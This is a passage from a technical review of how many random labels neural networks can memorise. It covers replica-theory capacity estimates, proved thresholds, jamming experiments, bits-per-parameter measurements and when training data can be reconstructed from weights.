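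| Activation | Tree, one step | Fully connected, equal overlaps | Fully connected, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| square | not given | 4 | 3.375 |

The gain comes from the neurons cancelling the linear part of the network's output. The sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, determines this part. In the calculation, the sum is zero for typical solutions at every load, so neurons with the same output sign have slightly negative overlaps. The linear part has only d coefficients in a network of qd weights, so it can fit few labels while adding to the size of the outputs. Removing it gives up almost no freedom and leaves the non-linear part to fit the labels. The square function has an average slope of zero, so it has no linear part to remove, and with equal overlaps its capacity is 4 in both types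 of network.

The 3.81 value for the ReLU is still an approximation because Nishiyama and Ohzeki stopped at one step. That step lowered the estimate by 31%, compared with 9% in the tree machine, so the remaining corrections may be larger here too.

They also trained fully connected networks of 10,000 weights with Adam and a hinge loss on the sign of the output, for at most 5,000 passes through the data. They varied the ratio of inputs to neurons from 0.5 to 50. At every ratio, ReLU networks failed above a load of about 2.5, which is 66% of the one-step capacity.

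The network in the running example, with 100 neurons in 100 dimensions, has one of those ratios. It could memorise about 25,000 random points, 2.5 times the 10,000 in the example. At the same load, 10,000 points would need about 40 neurons, whereas the proofs that apply to the running example require hundreds of thousands. The result is for Adam with fixed output weights, so it does not show what plain SGD would do.

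For erf networks, the load at which training failed depended on the number of inputs per neuron. At 50 inputs per neuron, the ratio closest to the theory's assumptions, training failed near a load of 3.8. In the theory, the one-step capacity is 4.19, and a new kind of solution appears at a load of about 3.95, along with many local minima. Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute the failure to those minima.

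For the ReLU, replica symmetry breaks at a load of 0.90, but Adam still found solutions at almost three times that load, so symmetry breaking alone does not stop training. No run exceeded the calculated capacity, although this is only a weak test of the theory.

### Which thresholds are proved

The figure of 2.65 comes from theoretical physics and has not been fully proved. According to Nishiyama and Ohzeki, Mihailo Stojnic published a series of proofs in 2023 and 2024 showing that the replica values for tree machines are upper bounds on the true capacities. A full proof would also need a matching lower bound, showing that solutions exist up to 2.65.

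The method has given a correct result before. Giorgio Parisi developed replica symmetry breaking to describe a model of disordered magnets, and Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for that model in 2006, as Chatterjee (2026) recounts in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*.

Much more is known about single neurons, and *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (Chen and Mourrat, 2026) reviews the results. Mathematicians have proved Gardner's formula for real-valued weights and margins of zero or more. Recent proofs also give a formula at every load for a softened version of the volume, in which a misclassified point penalises a weight setting without excluding it.

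*How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) proves Gardner's original formula for negative margins only when the load is below a small constant. The proof doesn't cover loads near capacity, where gradient descent fails.

The capacity of the neuron with ±1 weights took longer to prove. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted it in 1989, but later proofs of the lower and upper bounds depended on unverified numerical conditions. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verifies these conditions by computer and so proves that the capacity is 0.8330786.

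A two-layer model with a proved threshold appeared in 2026, but it is linear. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, consider a d × d matrix that has to link each of many random input vectors to its own random output vector. The matrix must give the correct output vector a higher score than all the others. If the matrix is the product of two layers with a narrower layer between them, the capacity depends on the width of that layer:

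| Inner width | Capacity: associations × ln(associations) / d² |
|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.31 |
| d/2 | 0.46 |
| d | 0.50 |

For d = 100, these formulas give about 750 associations at full width and 500 at a quarter of that width, although the narrower network has half as many weights as a single full matrix. Corrections to the formulas are large at this size, and trained networks stored more associations than the formulas predict.

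Giorlandino and colleagues proved the thresholds for a modified problem in which each input competes with its own separate set of outputs. The assumption of equal overlaps is exact there, even though the narrow networks are non-convex. They also proved that these thresholds are lower bounds on the network's capacity in the original problem, where all inputs share the same outputs. Barnfield and colleagues proved the matching upper bound for the full matrix in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). The upper bound for narrower layers is still open.

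## How many random labels trained networks fit in experiments

Researchers can directly measure how many random labels a finite network fits by training it on randomly labelled data and changing the size of the network or the data set until training fails.

### Shrinking a network until it fails

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on random labelled points. For each number of points, they started with a network wide enough to fit every label and reduced the width until training failed.

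The experiments used two training methods. The first was SGD on the cross-entropy loss for a million steps, with batches of up to 1,024 points and a learning rate of 0.01 for the first half and 0.001 for the rest. The second was full-batch Adam on a squared hinge loss for two million steps. With both methods, the number of parameters in the smallest network that fitted the labels was roughly proportional to the number of points. Neither the depth of the network nor the input dimension made much difference.

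To locate the limit more exactly, Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8,000 parameters with two, three or five hidden layers for 10 million steps. Below 2.8 points per parameter, the networks fitted every point with the right sign and the required margin. Above 2.9, about 6,000 of the roughly 23,000 points missed the margin. They compare this jump to jamming, in which loose grains lock into a solid once they are packed tightly enough.

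Just above the limit, most of those 6,000 points still have the right sign, but their outputs are too small. Some signs must be wrong at any minimum with a positive loss, because if all the signs were right, multiplying the output weights by a number slightly above 1 would lower the loss. The limit for the margin is therefore also the limit for the signs, provided that training reaches a minimum.

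All the networks in this more exact test had at least two hidden layers. Geiger and colleagues reported results for a single hidden layer only on images of handwritten digits, which they labelled odd or even and reduced to ten numbers each. On large sets of these images, networks with one, three and five hidden layers needed about the same number of parameters. For two-layer ReLU networks on random points, Nishiyama and Ohzeki's limit of about 2.5 points per weight is close to 2.8. At 2.8 points per parameter, the running example would need about 3,600 parameters, or 36 hidden neurons.

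### Why training rarely gets stuck in larger networks

Geiger and colleagues also estimated a size above which training cannot stop at a positive loss. At a minimum, the loss must not curve downwards in any direction in weight space. Its curvature has two parts:

- The slopes of the outputs at the points that miss the margin make the loss curve upwards, in at most one direction per point.
- The curvature of the outputs themselves makes the loss curve downwards in about half of all directions, for ReLU networks on random data.

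A minimum of a smooth loss therefore needs at least one unsatisfied point for each downward direction, or p/2 points. A ReLU network's loss can have a minimum with fewer, because it has kinks where a neuron's input is exactly zero at a data point, and a kink can hold the weights in place. In the experiments, kinks held the weights in place along 21% to 25% of all p directions, which leaves at least p/4 unsatisfied points. There are only m points, so training should not get stuck once p is above 4m.

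For 10,000 points this gives 40,000 parameters, or about 400 neurons. The proofs that cover the running example require tens of thousands of neurons or more. For tanh networks, which have no kinks, about 43% of the directions curve downwards, and the limit is about 2.3 parameters per point.

The estimate relies on a non-rigorous argument about the curvature and on measured numbers of kinks. It also assumes that the outputs remain sensitive to nearly all the weights. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, point out that this assumption can fail with badly chosen starting weights. If all the biases in one layer are very negative, for example, no signal gets through and the network outputs the same number for every input. With ordinary starting weights, they found that the outputs were insensitive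 only to the directions given by the scaling symmetry of each ReLU neuron, which removes one parameter per neuron.

### The effect of data, depth and optimiser

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues kept the network architecture fixed and enlarged the training set. Each time the network reached 100% training accuracy, they started again with new random weights and a larger random sample. If a run failed, they tried three more random seeds before accepting the result. Relaxing the requirement to 98% accuracy changed little.

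Most of their experiments used synthetic images in ten classes, from a collection of 20 million. The number of randomly labelled images that a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, but stayed well below that number. Geiger and colleagues' networks, by contrast, fitted almost three points per parameter.

Two differences in the data help explain this gap. A label with ten possible values contains 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a binary label, and images resemble one another much more than random points do. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues replaced the images with Gaussian noise, both fully connected and convolutional networks fitted more examples. They suggest that noise is easier to separate because its points lie far apart in high dimensions.

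With true labels, SGD fitted more images than gradient descent on the full data set, and about as many as Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales its steps using estimates of the loss's curvature. SGD and Shampoo had no such advantage with random labels. Geiger and colleagues likewise found that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate schedule had only a mild effect on where their transition occurred.

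ReLU networks fitted more examples than tanh networks, even though training reached a minimum with both. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues think the ReLU helps by improving generalisation, but that would not help a network fit random labels. The calculated capacity of tree committee machines is also higher with the ReLU, but by a smaller margin, with 2.65 points per weight compared with 2.31 for tanh.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers to image networks used parameters more efficiently than widening them, including on random labels, but Geiger and colleagues found no benefit from depth in fully connected networks. In both studies, the number of examples the networks could fit grew about linearly with the number of parameters. Hand-built deep networks can memorise m separated points with about √m parameters, but neither study found evidence that gradient training reaches such solutions.

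### Bits per parameter

Researchers often express capacity in bits per parameter to compare tasks with different kinds of labels. Each random ±1 label counts as one bit, so the limit of 2.8 points per parameter is also 2.8 bits per parameter.

The measure can also give partial credit. For labels with V possible values, Song and Ye add up, over all the examples,

log₂ V + log₂ (the probability that the network gives to the correct label)

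With two possible labels, an example counts as 1 bit if the network gives the correct label a probability of 1, 0.85 bits if the probability is 0.9, 0 bits if it is 0.5, and −1 bit if it is 0.25. The capacity is the largest total for any single data set, among data sets of different sizes.

Morris and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew the tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each sequence 704. They ran Adam for a million steps with batches of 2,048 sequences. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits each model stored rose and then levelled off.

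The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

Weight precision affects capacity more when it is very low. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures how much factual knowledge language models store, and reports a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after a thousand exposures to the data. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

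Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 comes from much smaller transformers, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 to 9,300 random examples. Each example had four input tokens and one label out of 115 possible values. Each label contains 6.8 bits, so the models stored about one label for every nine parameters.

Their training method may have kept the figure low. It used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step, and dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the number of examples their convolutional networks could fit.

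The last column of the table shows how many hidden neurons, with 100 weights each, are needed to store the running example's 10,000 bits at each measured rate.

| Measurement | Network | Bits per parameter | Neurons for 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | fully connected, 2 to 5 hidden layers | 2.8 | 36 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | convolutional, 8-bit weights | about 0.8 | about 120 |
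| Song and Ye | small transformers | 0.785 | 127 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | language models storing facts | 2 | 50 |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-2 architecture, 16-bit weights | 3.5 | 29 |

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report that their 8-bit convolutional networks fitted about one randomly labelled image for every four parameters. Assuming ten classes, each random label carries about 3.3 bits, so the networks fitted about 0.8 bits per parameter.

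The transformer rates do not predict the size of a two-layer network. A transformer learns a vector for each token, so training can move the inputs apart, while the random points in the running example are fixed. It also has several layers, and the counting bound for ReLU networks can count a weight again at every later layer.

A transformer's outputs also differ, because it scores every possible label separately. Baum's construction shows that threshold networks with many outputs can store more labels per weight.

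Even within one type of network, the number of bits in the labels does not determine how hard they are to fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, into fewer classes. Their small convolutional networks then fitted fewer randomly labelled images, although each label contained fewer bits.

### How the required size and training time grow

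Attri and Guth measured how wide a convolutional network must be to memorise different numbers of CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They trained networks of eight widths on sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and stopped each run at 100% accuracy or after 100 epochs (passes through the training set).

The required width grew approximately as m^0.4. The number of weights in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so the required parameter count grew about as m^0.8. Fitting 16 times as many images took about nine times as many parameters. An exponent below 1 cannot hold indefinitely, because a weight of fixed precision can store only a fixed number of bits.

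When random pixels replaced the images, the width grew as m^0.5 to m^0.7, so the number of parameters grew at least in proportion to m. Random pixels were harder to memorise than photographs with random labels, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found Gaussian noise easier.

For one fairly wide network, Attri and Guth summarised the time needed to reach 95% accuracy on random labels as

epochs ≈ 35 + 75,000/m

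This gives 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. But each epoch on the larger set has 16 times as many steps, so the total rises from about 1,700 steps to about 17,000.

Training takes much longer when a network is close to its capacity. Song and Ye measured how many epochs their transformers needed to reach 99% accuracy on random labels and found that this depended mainly on f, the share of the capacity that the labels took up:

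epochs ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

According to this formula, a network needs about 37 epochs to fit labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to fit labels that fill half of it. Attri and Guth's wide network had millions of weights for at most 166,000 bits of labels, so it was probably far from its capacity. That may be why more data did not slow its training in the same way.

The formula also shows how much a stopping rule can change a measured capacity. Song and Ye allowed at most 5,000 epochs, which corresponds to f of about 0.54. Defining capacity as the largest data set that a network fits to 99% within that limit would give about half their figure.

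Their averages leave out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that did not finish, so the real increase is probably steeper than the formula suggests. They also measured accuracy during training, with dropout on. Switching dropout off for the test shortened the times by a factor of 2 to 14.

### Unfitted and unfittable labels

A run can fail because of its training settings, even when the network is large enough. In one of Attri and Guth's experiments, a wide network memorised random pixels with a batch size of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01. When they raised both settings in proportion to the size of the data set, the same network, trained on the same data, failed to memorise sets of 12,500 images or more within 100 epochs.

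The network had millions of weights, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why it failed to memorise some of the data. Attri and Guth describe this data as not memorised "within the observed training horizon" and do not assign it a memorisation time. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the irregular results may also be due to chance.

Too little training can completely hide the limit on how many random labels a network can fit. When Geiger and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers for fewer steps, errors always remained on the larger data sets, so they found no network size that could fit them. The smallest size that worked became proportional to the number of points only in long runs. In one test by Morris and colleagues, networks trained on two of the largest data sets stored only about 3.0 and 2.0 million bits, compared with about 3.6 million for smaller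 sets. Morris and colleagues expected both figures to rise with more training.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried to rule out unfinished training by checking that each run had reached a minimum. They required a small gradient, a stable loss, and a Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) with no negative eigenvalues, because a negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction.

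Geiger and colleagues' results suggest that this check is difficult to apply. A tanh network with 2,232 parameters and 11,000 random points still had 11 negative Hessian eigenvalues after 10 million Adam steps, and 6 after 100 million. In their ReLU networks, the number of negative eigenvalues at the end of training was about 10% of the number of parameters. Kinks in the loss, which the Hessian does not capture, may prevent the loss from falling along some of the corresponding directions. A ReLU network could therefore fail the check even when no small change to its weights would lower the loss.

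Rounding errors can also make a network appear to lack capacity. In one set of runs by Spigler and colleagues, each with more than 20,000 points, 14 runs ended with only one to four unsatisfied points. They blame numerical precision, because the problem was worse with 32-bit numbers.

Even a network stuck at a true local minimum might fit the labels if trained from different starting weights. Morris and colleagues therefore treat their own figures as lower bounds on capacity. Proving that a network cannot fit the labels requires an argument that covers all possible weights. For two-layer ReLU networks, the sign-pattern count rules out at most six neurons in the running example, while the jamming experiments suggest that 36 are enough for training.

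### Recovering the inputs takes far more parameters

In privacy research, memorisation often means that someone can reconstruct the training examples from the trained weights. A network can predict every label correctly without making this reconstruction possible. In the running example, the labels contain 10,000 bits, while the inputs are a million numbers.

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose hidden weights keep their random starting values, so training changes only the p output weights. The network fits m labels once p exceeds about m. Reconstructing all m inputs, each with d coordinates, becomes possible when p is well above dm. Intuitively, the dm unknown coordinates have to be worked out from the p trained weights.

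Each training point produces a list of hidden neuron outputs. Training from zero with the squared error leaves the output weights equal to a weighted sum of these lists. Given the hidden weights, their method can therefore start with m random points and move them by gradient descent until a weighted sum of the new points' lists equals the trained output weights.

With 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, the training error reached zero at about 100 output weights. The reconstruction error did not drop until there were around 307,200 output weights, which is the number of images times the numbers in each (dm). With ten times as many weights, the reconstructed images looked almost the same as the originals, although some from ReLU networks came out as negatives.

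Iurada and colleagues proved part of this. Suppose the lists of m candidate points can be combined into the list of every training point. If p is well above dm and m is at most a constant times d, each candidate must lie close to some training point. They proved only for m = 2 that the candidates cover all the training points. In practice the method only matches the trained weights, and this has not been proved to be enough. The theorem does not cover the running example, where m is d², but the same formula would give a million output weights, and so a million hidden neurons.

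The method also worked on two-layer networks with both layers trained, but the threshold applied only to the output weights. For ten CIFAR-10 images and ten outputs, dm is 30,720, which corresponds to 3,072 hidden neurons. The hidden layer has another 9.4 million weights, so the whole network has about 300 times dm parameters.

Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can reconstruct the whole data set when p is far below dm, because weights of fixed precision would hold too few bits. Individual examples could still be reconstructed from smaller networks, since models tend to memorise outliers.
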